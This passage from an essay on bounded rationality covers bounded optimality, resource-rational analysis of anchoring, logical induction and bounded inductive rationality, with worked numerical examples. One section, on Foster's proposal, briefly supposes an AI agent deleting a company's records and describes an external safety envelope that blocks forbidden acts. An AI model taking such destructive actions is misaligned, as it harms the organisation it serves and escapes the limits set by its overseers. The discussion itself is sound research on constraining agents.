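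Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for the resources its own thinking uses, and they prefer to leave those resources out of the agent's calculations. In their model, the agent keeps improving its answer until something interrupts it, and then acts on the best answer so far. To an observer, the agent seems to have weighed utility against the resources used. They also describe an agent that inspects options at random until it finds one that is good enough. If one option in 50 is good enough, the agent has to inspect about 50 on average, whether there are a thousand options or a million.

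Neither of these agents needs to reason about its own reasoning. As with Carroll's regress, an agent can act on a disposition without consulting it. The remaining question is which disposition an agent should have.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), propose to judge the program that produces an agent's acts rather than the acts themselves or the deliberation before each one. They define an agent function as a rule that gives an act for every possible history of what the agent has perceived. A perfectly rational agent has the best agent function, but usually no program can produce it in time. Their example is chess under tournament rules on an ordinary computer, where a program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play but would lose on time long before it finished.

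They therefore distinguish what is computable from what is feasible. An agent function is computable if some program eventually produces the right acts. It is feasible on a machine M if some program that runs on M produces them *when they are due*. Let L_M be the set of all programs that M can run. The value of a program l is the average utility of what happens when M runs it, over a set **E** of environments with probabilities p(E):

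V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

The best program is then

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M,

where "argmax" means the program for which the value is highest. An agent that runs this program has the property of bounded optimality. Some such program must exist, because a machine can hold only finitely many. With eight megabytes of memory there are 2 to the power of about 67 million possible programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess.

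The definition also accounts for the time spent deciding how long to think. Suppose each unit of thinking time lowers the value of the result by the same amount c, and the machine can choose among procedures that each have a quality q and a running time t. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. In the earlier example, this program takes three steps and acts, and it gets the full 5.75 because it doesn't calculate how many steps to take. Someone may have to do that calculation once, but a loss of 0.5 spread over a hundred decisions is only 0.005 per decision.

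### Sorting the mail

Their main example is a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. It has to finish with a letter before the next one arrives, and it doesn't know exactly when that will be. It can run several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

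Suppose that one network takes 2 seconds and reads 20% of postcodes correctly, another takes 5 seconds and reads 50%, and a third takes 7 seconds and reads 70%. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. (Russell and Subramanian use these figures to illustrate their formula, and real sorters are far more accurate.)

| Program | Calculation | Letters sorted correctly |
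|---|---|---|
| 2-second network | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
| 5-second network | 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| 7-second network | 0.3 × 0.7 | 21% |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 25% |

The most accurate network usually runs out of time, so it is not the best choice. Running the quick network first provides an answer in case the letter comes early, but delays the 5-second network by 2 seconds. With these figures, the two effects cancel out. If the quick network read 30% of postcodes correctly, the sequence would sort 30% of letters and be better than any single network.

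Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter with 40 networks to choose from. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a finite agent in an unpredictable world will generally benefit from a range of responses, from crude and quick to careful and slow.

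### Asymptotic bounded optimality

The exact best program may depend on trivial details of the machine, and a slightly faster chip could change it. Computer scientists meet a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and deal with it by ignoring constant factors in the running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some number k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, l does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. More exactly, there must be a k and an n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

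V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**),

where V* is the program's worst result in environments of complexity n.

The looser standard makes it possible to build one program for many time limits. The program runs the best procedure for a limit of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. With the three networks from the example, it does nothing at first, runs the 2-second network twice, and then runs the 7-second one. The time wasted on earlier runs is limited. If a procedure needs T seconds, the first limit long enough for it is less than 2T, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4T in total. On a machine four times as fast, the program therefore never falls behind that procedure running on the slower machine. In the example, it has the 7-second network's answer after 2.75 seconds, while the rival sequence on the slower machine needs 7 seconds to produce the 5-second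 network's answer.

Whether a factor of four matters depends on the agent's situation. An engineer can often buy a faster machine, but the theorem doesn't help an animal that dies because it took four times as long to notice a predator.

### Resource-rational analysis of people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use a similar idea to explain how people think. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), they recommend that researchers first state the problem that a mental ability solves, then make assumptions about which operations the brain can perform and what resources these use. The researchers work out which procedure best balances results against resource use, and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise their assumptions and try again.

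One habit they try to explain this way is anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65, whereas an ideal agent would have ignored the wheel.

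Lieder and Griffiths favour the explanation that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it in steps towards what they know. The first steps help most, so at some point another one isn't worth the time. Suppose, for illustration, that each step covers half the remaining distance to the answer a person would reach if she thought indefinitely, and that this answer is the same for both groups. The numbers on the wheel were 55 apart and the estimates 20 apart, so 36% of the distance remained. This corresponds to about a step and a half towards an answer of about 34%. Stopping so early makes sense if each step takes a lot of time. In the example with net values, three steps leave an eighth of the distance, but if each step reduced the net value by 2 instead of 1, the best number of steps would be two, leaving a quarter.

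If the explanation is right, people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for errors is high. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the two penalties separately in experiments published in 2018 and found both effects. But Tversky and Kahneman reported that paying people for accuracy had not reduced anchoring in their experiment. Perhaps their subjects knew so little about the United Nations that they couldn't tell which way to adjust, in which case more thought would not have helped much.

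Lieder and Griffiths treat optimal use of the mind's resources as a working assumption, and don't claim that people always achieve it. Where the assumption is true, the same theory describes the mechanism and gives the standard for judging it. Cohen thought the mechanism and the standard had to agree, but on this approach whether they do is an empirical question.

### Rational inquiry

Many philosophers judge people only by whether their beliefs and preferences are coherent, an approach Stein calls the Standard Picture. Thorstad's series of blog posts *Inquiry under bounds* points out that this picture requires the same of "toddlers, teenagers, thirty-somethings and toads", although their minds work very differently. Nobody doubts that an agent's body affects which physical acts are rational for it. A toddler, for example, ought not to carry a heavy suitcase that her parents ought to carry.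 Thorstad argues that the make-up of an agent's mind likewise affects which mental acts are rational for it.

When people violate the Standard Picture, we can blame them or the theory, and Thorstad thinks we should sometimes blame the theory. For example, someone might compare flats by rent, but go by size when the rents are within $50 of each other.

| Flat | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 60 m² |
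| B | $1,040 | 70 m² |
| C | $1,080 | 80 m² |

A woman choosing between three flats prefers B to A and C to B because they are larger, but A to C because it is much cheaper, so her preferences are not transitive. Yet her rule is quick and usually picks a good flat. Tversky suggested in 1969 that a method of this sort may be better once we account for the difficulty of a decision and the errors people make.

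Following Simon, Thorstad asks mainly how people should inquire rather than what they should believe. In his book of the same title, he defends a view he calls reason-responsive consequentialism. Roughly, the reasons for and against a way of inquiring come from its consequences, such as how accurate its results are and how long it takes, and an agent inquires rationally if it responds well to those reasons. An agent can respond to a reason without calculating its weight. The woman looking for a flat may search longer when more is at stake simply because she is disposed to, so the regress doesn't start.

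Thorstad's account leaves more to judgement than bounded optimality does, since it gives no formula for how well an agent must respond. But it applies more directly to a person in the middle of an inquiry, such as someone deciding whether to view one more flat. It would be odd for her to ask instead which of all the programs her brain could run is the best.

### Whom does the standard address?

A mail sorter cannot choose its program, so the advice to run the best one must be meant for someone else. Russell and Subramanian accept this, observing that "it is over programs that designers have control". They treat the utility function as external to the agent and part of the problem its designer has to solve. In Levi's terms, bounded optimality is a blueprint for the designer rather than a tool for the agent's self-criticism. On the weak reading of the error condition, it isn't a norm for the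 sorter.

People are different because they partly design themselves. Someone who notices that she spends too long over menus can decide to order the first dish that appeals to her, and she may or may not keep to this policy. Choosing a policy also takes thought, which she has to do with the same brain, but one choice can cover many meals. Russell and Subramanian leave this case largely open. They study learning that takes place outside the agent, and they expect that a small agent that learned for itself would have to keep rewriting its program as the program became obsolete.

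The best policy can also give a bad result on a particular occasion. The sorter's best program will misread some letters that a slower network would have read correctly. If a person can *see* that her policy is about to give a bad result, it seems perverse to follow it. A defender can reply that the best policy already allows for exceptions that are easy to notice, and that she won't notice the hard ones. This is mostly convincing, but she might notice a hard one by luck. She then has a good reason to depart from her policy, and a standard for policies cannot explain why. We still seem to need a standard for acts, as in Thorstad's example of the hotel room.

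### Can the designer find the best program?

For the mail sorter, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways to select from 40 networks, even if the selected ones always run in order of accuracy. The search is still manageable, because Russell and Subramanian give a method that finds the best sequence in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of networks, provided that the arrival times follow one of a few simple patterns. They also show that the designer can work with estimates of the networks' accuracy. If the networks come within 0.02 of the best possible accuracy, and the estimates are off by at most 0.01, the resulting program is very likely to be within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best.

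Nobody knows how to find the best eight-megabyte chess program. Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal when the range of programs is large. The complaint against the ideal theory was that it demands more than a finite agent can compute, and bounded optimality makes the same kind of demand on the designer, who is also finite.

The complaint is less serious here because the designer has far more time than the agent and can compare two programs without knowing the best one. A tournament between two chess programs, for example, is good evidence of which is better. But Christensen and Staffel defend coherence in much the same way, as an ideal that agents approach without reaching. Bounded optimality is more realistic about what the agent can do, but as a demand on the designer it is as idealised as the theory it replaces.

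### Which environments count?

Even on the same machine, the best program depends on the environments the designer has in mind. Of the original three networks, the 5-second one is a best program if the next letter may come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the letter always comes after exactly 8 seconds, the 7-second network is best, and if it always comes after exactly 3 seconds, the 2-second network is.

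Defenders of this approach regard it as an advantage that judgments of rationality depend on the environment. Thorstad writes that we should never ask whether a way of thinking is rational without specifying the environment. Someone who trusts her first impression of people may do well in her home village and badly among professional swindlers.

But somebody has to decide how broad the set of environments should be. Suppose Lipman's 500-digit number happens not to be prime, and the set contains only this one problem. The best program then takes the gamble at once without looking at the number. An agent that ran it would be right by accident, and nobody would call it rational. If the set contains every 500-digit number, being right about this one gives the program no special merit. If it contains every problem that anyone could describe, the hardness results suggest that no program will do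 well across the whole set.

The natural choice is the environments the agent is likely to meet, weighted by their probability. This brings back a difficulty with small worlds, since the formula uses the probabilities p(E) but leaves their source unspecified. If they are the agent's own credences, an agent with absurd credences could have an optimal program for a world that doesn't exist. If they are the real frequencies, neither the agent nor its designer may know them.

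### Is everything optimal under some limit?

If we may assume any limits we like, we can describe almost any behaviour as the best that an agent could do. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say that for any policy one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Their own theory provides an example. An agent starts with probabilities Q(x) of choosing each option x, and deliberation changes them to P(x). Its aim is to maximise

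Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from where it started, and a larger α reduces the penalty for that movement. When α is very large, the agent always chooses the best option.

Suppose an agent has two options, with utilities 1 and 0, and is initially equally likely to choose either. The formula gives the better option a probability of eᵅ/(eᵅ + 1), which is 0.73 when α is 1. If an agent chooses the better option only 60% of the time, we can set α to 0.41 and call its behaviour optimal. Ortega and colleagues also allow negative values of α, for which the agent's policy minimises the formula instead. Even an agent that chooses the worse option 60% of the time therefore has a suitable α.

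Expected utility theory faced the same problem when an observer inferred an agent's utilities from the choice being examined. The solution here is similar, in that the agent's limits have to stay fixed from one choice to the next. If α is 0.41 and the gap between the two utilities doubles, the agent should now choose the better option 69% of the time. If the agent still chooses that option 60% of the time, the account is wrong, or at least incomplete. Lieder and Griffiths ran this kind of test in their anchoring experiments by changing the costs and checking whether people's estimates changed as predicted.

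Such tests show whether a set of assumed limits describes an agent well. They don't show that the agent is blameless. Suppose that a man's estimates fit the model perfectly if we assume that he finds it extremely unpleasant to consider that he might be wrong. We could enter this as a high cost of thinking, and his stubbornness would then count as optimal. Carr's question about which limits are excuses therefore arises again, and the formula cannot answer it, since it treats every cost alike. (Thorstad's requirement that explanations be scientifically plausible excludes invented limits, but not real ones that we would rather criticise.)

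### How long a program should think

Some recent work on AI systems applies the same ideas. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out more reasoning before answering, but every word takes time and money. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model to keep its reasoning to a length set by the user. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with the gap between the actual and requested lengths. The user therefore decides how much reasoning a question warrants, and the model only has to use that amount well.

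In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) applies Simon's idea to the question of when an AI agent has behaved correctly. Computer scientists usually call a program correct if its output meets a specification, however long it took. Foster suggests judging an agent instead by whether its decisions were sensible for a system with its knowledge, time and resources. An agent must continually decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on its next decision, and how much risk to accept, so managing its limits is part of its task.

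Foster mentions several ways to make this precise. One is to limit an agent's regret, the difference between the best possible result and the agent's own. In the example with steps of thought, a decision made after three steps is worth 8.75 out of a possible 10, so the regret is 1.25 before any deduction for thinking. Another is to set a threshold, as Simon did, and call any result above it correct.

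Neither of these is enough for the worst outcomes. An agent that deletes a company's records is not excused because the decision was reasonable for a system with little time to think. Foster therefore adds a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goals. If the agent can invent its own plans, it may be impossible to prove in advance that every plan will stay within the envelope. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, with a small, trusted mechanism that blocks forbidden acts. The agent then conforms to these limits without having to follow them as rules, as Ulysses did when his crew tied him to the mast.

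## Is there a standard that a computable agent can be proved to meet?

A designer who aims at bounded optimality usually has no proof of having achieved it. Two later theories, logical induction for credences and bounded inductive rationality for choices, each state a standard and describe an algorithm that provably meets it. Both standards apply only in the long run.

### Credences as prices

Hacking's rules specify how a person's credences should fit together once she knows that one proposition implies another, but not what they should be while she only suspects it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise an answer they had set out at length in *Logical Induction*. They treat an agent's credences as prices in a market. Every sentence of arithmetic has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing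 if it is false. If the agent's credence in a sentence is 0.6, anyone may buy that sentence's share from the agent, or sell it to the agent, for 60 cents. The agent sets new prices every day while a slow theorem prover adds to a public list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and chooses which shares to buy and sell. We consider only traders whose running time on day n is polynomial in n. Each day, we value the trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. An agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

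Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares worth $10, and gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader never risked more than $5 and its gains have no limit, so the agent is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "P or Q" but proves neither P nor Q. A trader buys ten shares of P at 20 cents and ten shares of Q at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "P or Q" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only after a proof would price provability instead of truth.

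One such standard comes from a weakened Dutch book argument. The bookmaker must work in polynomial time, and a single win does not count against the agent, whether it is 90 cents on a digit of π or a million dollars.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the agent has to choose prices at which the orders balance. There may be no such prices if the orders can change abruptly as the prices change. For example, if traders bought the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, no price would balance the market. The theory therefore requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices.

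Suppose there is only one sentence, with price p. One trader orders 0.9 − p shares and another orders 2 × (0.6 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.7. At 70 cents, the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the agent risks nothing. With many sentences, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees prices at which the traders together buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so they can't gain. The algorithm uses this as follows:

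1. It lists all the polynomial-time traders and on day n uses the first n of them.
2. For trader number k and every whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars, and scales down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than that.
3. It multiplies each copy's orders by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and adds them all up, as if they came from one combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

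Over all days, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If one of the copies could gain without limit, so could the combined trader, because the other copies can only lose a limited amount. So no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

The weights also limit how much a trader can win. The copies' weighted losses add up to at most $2, so the weighted gain of any one copy is at most $3. Trader k with a budget of b dollars can therefore win up to 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a budget of $1, the limit is $12 for the first trader but more than $6 billion for the thirtieth, so it gives little reassurance about later traders.

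No one could run this algorithm for long. To keep the copies within their budgets, it has to value their shares under every truth assignment that the listed theorems allow. For 138 independent sentences, that means working through the truth table that Cherniak's machine could not finish. The algorithm also searches for prices by trying one list after another. *Logical Induction* describes the running time as "abysmal" and says that logical inductors are not for practical use.

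### What a logical inductor learns

The proof of each property of a logical inductor describes a trader who could exploit an agent that lacked it. For example, the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining more than 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are also coherent, as the ideal theory requires. If they weren't, a trader could keep buying underpriced sentences and selling overpriced ones. The limiting credence in a sentence that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes is strictly between 0 and 1.

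Coherence in the limit is not very impressive on its own. An agent could start with a credence of 0 in every theorem and raise each credence to 1 when it saw the proof. The more useful results concern what a logical inductor believes before it sees the proofs. Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes extremely long to run, and the general claim that it prints only these can't be proved in arithmetic. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but takes a very long time to prove. The agent's credence in the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust the formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proof.

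If no polynomial-time program can find a pattern in a sequence of claims, a logical inductor learns how often the claims are true. For example, its credence that the nth decimal digit of π is a 7 approaches 0.1 as n grows, provided that these digits are hard to predict.

It also handles sentences about its own credences, such as "on day n, the agent's credence in this sentence is below 0.8". High confidence would make this sentence false, and low confidence would make it true. When there is one such sentence for each day, the agent's credence in that day's sentence approaches 0.8, so closely that no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.8 it will fall on. The program Predictor failed with Contrary because it could not give an intermediate credence and had to answer either "red" or "white". Apart from such paradoxical cases, a logical inductor also trusts its later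 credences. Roughly, its current credence in a sentence, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, is at least 0.95. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent proof system from having the corresponding trust in its own proofs.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that logical induction could help programs that play against each other. FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or it doesn't. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

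*Logical Induction* reports that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain in the limit of every true claim of the form "for all x" as it sees the claim hold in case after case. A logical inductor is coherent in the limit but does not meet the second requirement, though it seems a reasonable one. It also lacks a way to decide which questions are worth thinking about, something Savage asked for in 1967.

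### A bet on a distant digit

An agent could choose acts by expected utility, using a logical inductor's credences, but it would also need to know what would happen if it did something it is almost certain not to do. The program in the five-and-ten problem went wrong on this point. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead sets a standard for the choices themselves.

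Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that can either take a sure payment of 0.6 or receive the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the ideal theory, the agent should calculate the digit, choose it if it is 1, and take the 0.6 otherwise. No realistic agent can do that calculation. They think it is rational to take the 0.6 if the agent can't predict such digits better than chance.

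The digit isn't random, since mathematics fixes it. But suppose the agent faces this choice a thousand times with a different digit each time. To gain from betting, it would have to bet mainly on the digits that are 1, and by assumption it can't run any program that picks those out. Whatever method it uses to select bets, it will win about half of them, so each bet earns about 0.5 on average and costs it about 0.1 compared with the sure payment. For this agent, the digits are no different from coin tosses. (Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this hard to predict, although they appear to be.)

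### Promises and tests

In the general theory, the agent makes an endless series of choices. In each round t it sees a list of options, picks one, and gets a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward another option would have given. It also states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ for it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where hₜ is greater than eₜ.

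Relative to a given set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time, a boundedly rational inductive agent has to satisfy two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** For every ε > 0, there is a round after which the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far never exceeds ε.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or there is a set M of test rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended and the hypothesis did badly. More exactly, the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test rounds up to T goes to minus infinity as T runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

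Suppose the bet is on a new digit of π in every round, and the sure payment alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. This promise always holds, so the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. In tests it earns about 0.5 on average, so its record improves with testing and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

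The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 in the rounds with a sure payment of 0.4 and at least 0.6 in the others, for an average of 0.55. Because it may not overestimate, it must actually earn 0.55 on average. To do so, it has to bet when the sure payment is 0.4 and take the sure payment when it is 0.6, in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Always betting would earn only 0.5 on average, as would always taking the sure payment.

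A third hypothesis might promise 0.7 for the bet. The agent has to test it, but loses little by doing so. If the agent tests it in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it runs only 1,000 tests in the first million rounds. It loses at most about 0.1 per test, which averages out to 0.0001 per round over the million rounds. Across the tests, the hypothesis falls short of its promises by about 200 in total, so the agent may keep rejecting it.

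The promises prevent an unfair comparison between policies. Suppose each option is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the number it picks. One policy picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. An agent that followed whichever policy had earned more would choose the second, worse policy if it had tried the first mainly in rounds where every number was small. But a hypothesis that recommends the largest number and promises exactly that number passes every test.

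### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises and bids 0.7 but delivers 0.5 on average loses an average of 0.2 per win. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that one that runs out of money can eventually bid again. In their example, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit, but the average amount paid out per round approaches zero.

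The average overestimation is at most the total allowance divided by the number of rounds, or about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds, so the agent's estimates are quickly about right or too low. Finding good options may take far longer. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.5 or a sure 0.6 in every round. The first hypothesis recommends the 0.5 and the tenth recommends the 0.6, both make accurate promises, and no other hypothesis promises anything. If earlier hypotheses win ties, the tenth can't win until its allowance exceeds 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds, so the agent takes the 0.5 until then.

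An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would shorten the wait to about 660 rounds, but average overestimation could then reach 0.10 after 1,000 rounds. The theory permits both allowances.

The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, but only slightly more. Otherwise one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice in each round, recommend something else, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it. So a finite agent can meet the standard, but only relative to programs that use slightly less computing time than it does.

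### Choices that depend on the agent

In another of their examples, option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option can't exist here, because it would know that whichever option it chose, the other was worth more.

A boundedly rational inductive agent has no such difficulty, because B yields 0 whenever the agent takes it. A hypothesis that recommends B and promises 1 fails every test. A hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.5 is right every time, so the agent learns to choose A in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent could never have collected the 1 that B would have yielded in those rounds, and the theory assigns no value to options the agent doesn't take.

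Causal decision theorists will not like that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It does so because a hypothesis that recommends one box can keep a much higher promise of reward than one that recommends both. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory generally agrees with evidential decision theory in such cases.

They defend this with a variant of the problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first option, which is worth 0.25 + p/2. The second option is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first gets 0.75, but the second would have given it 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes the second gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would have given it the same. Minimising regret therefore leads to the lower reward. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can reply that the second option is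 never worse, whatever p is, and that the agent cannot now change its past habits.

When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, the theory guarantees only that each will average at least 1 in the long run, which an agent could secure by defecting. The theory allows them to learn to cooperate and get 2 each, but also to defect almost all the time and get little more than 1.

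The requirement to test has a serious drawback. It solves the five-and-ten problem, because the agent has to try the $10 if some hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward for it than the agent expects to get. But the requirement also applies to a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for drinking petrol. If the agent keeps rejecting this hypothesis, it has to drink petrol infinitely often. In the theory, a bad choice reduces the reward by at most 1, another round always follows, and the agent aims only at the reward in the current round, but a real agent might not survive the first test.

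### What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

Oesterheld and colleagues write that there "cannot exist" a theory that tells us how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem, or at what odds to bet with colleagues on an unproved conjecture. They don't prove this, but computational limits alone do seem unable to settle a single case because, as with Lipman's 500-digit number, some program gives the right answer at once without looking at the question. To ask whether any fast program does better than chance, we need a series of questions.

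It seems sensible for someone who has to decide today whether to bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit to treat it as part of a series in which 0.5 was the right credence, but the digit belongs to many series, and neither theory gives a way to choose among them. A logical inductor relies on methods that have predicted well so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead looks for estimates based on arguments about the quantity in question. It builds on a proposal to presume that two quantities are independent until an argument shows otherwise. This approach might be more informative about a single question.

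Another option is to replace unlimited gains with a measurable quantity. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does this by training language models against a bettor that has limited powers and learns to find inconsistencies. The amount this bettor wins can show that one set of credences is worse than another today, which a guarantee about the limit cannot do.

Without such a measure, an agent cannot violate either standard by anything it does in a finite time. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor would still be one if it had set different prices on any finite number of days. An agent could therefore price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for its first billion days and still qualify. Similarly, a billion foolish choices make no difference to a long-run average if the later rounds stay the same. So even on the logical reading of the error condition, neither standard is a norm for a single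 choice, because no possible agent could violate it by making one.

A defender can say that both standards apply to programs, which we can judge by what they would do if they ran for ever, even if they are stopped after a week. Judged this way, a program can violate the standards, and most do. But this doesn't help us choose between two programs that meet the same standard when one learns to take the 0.6 after 660 rounds and the other after 3 × 10²¹.
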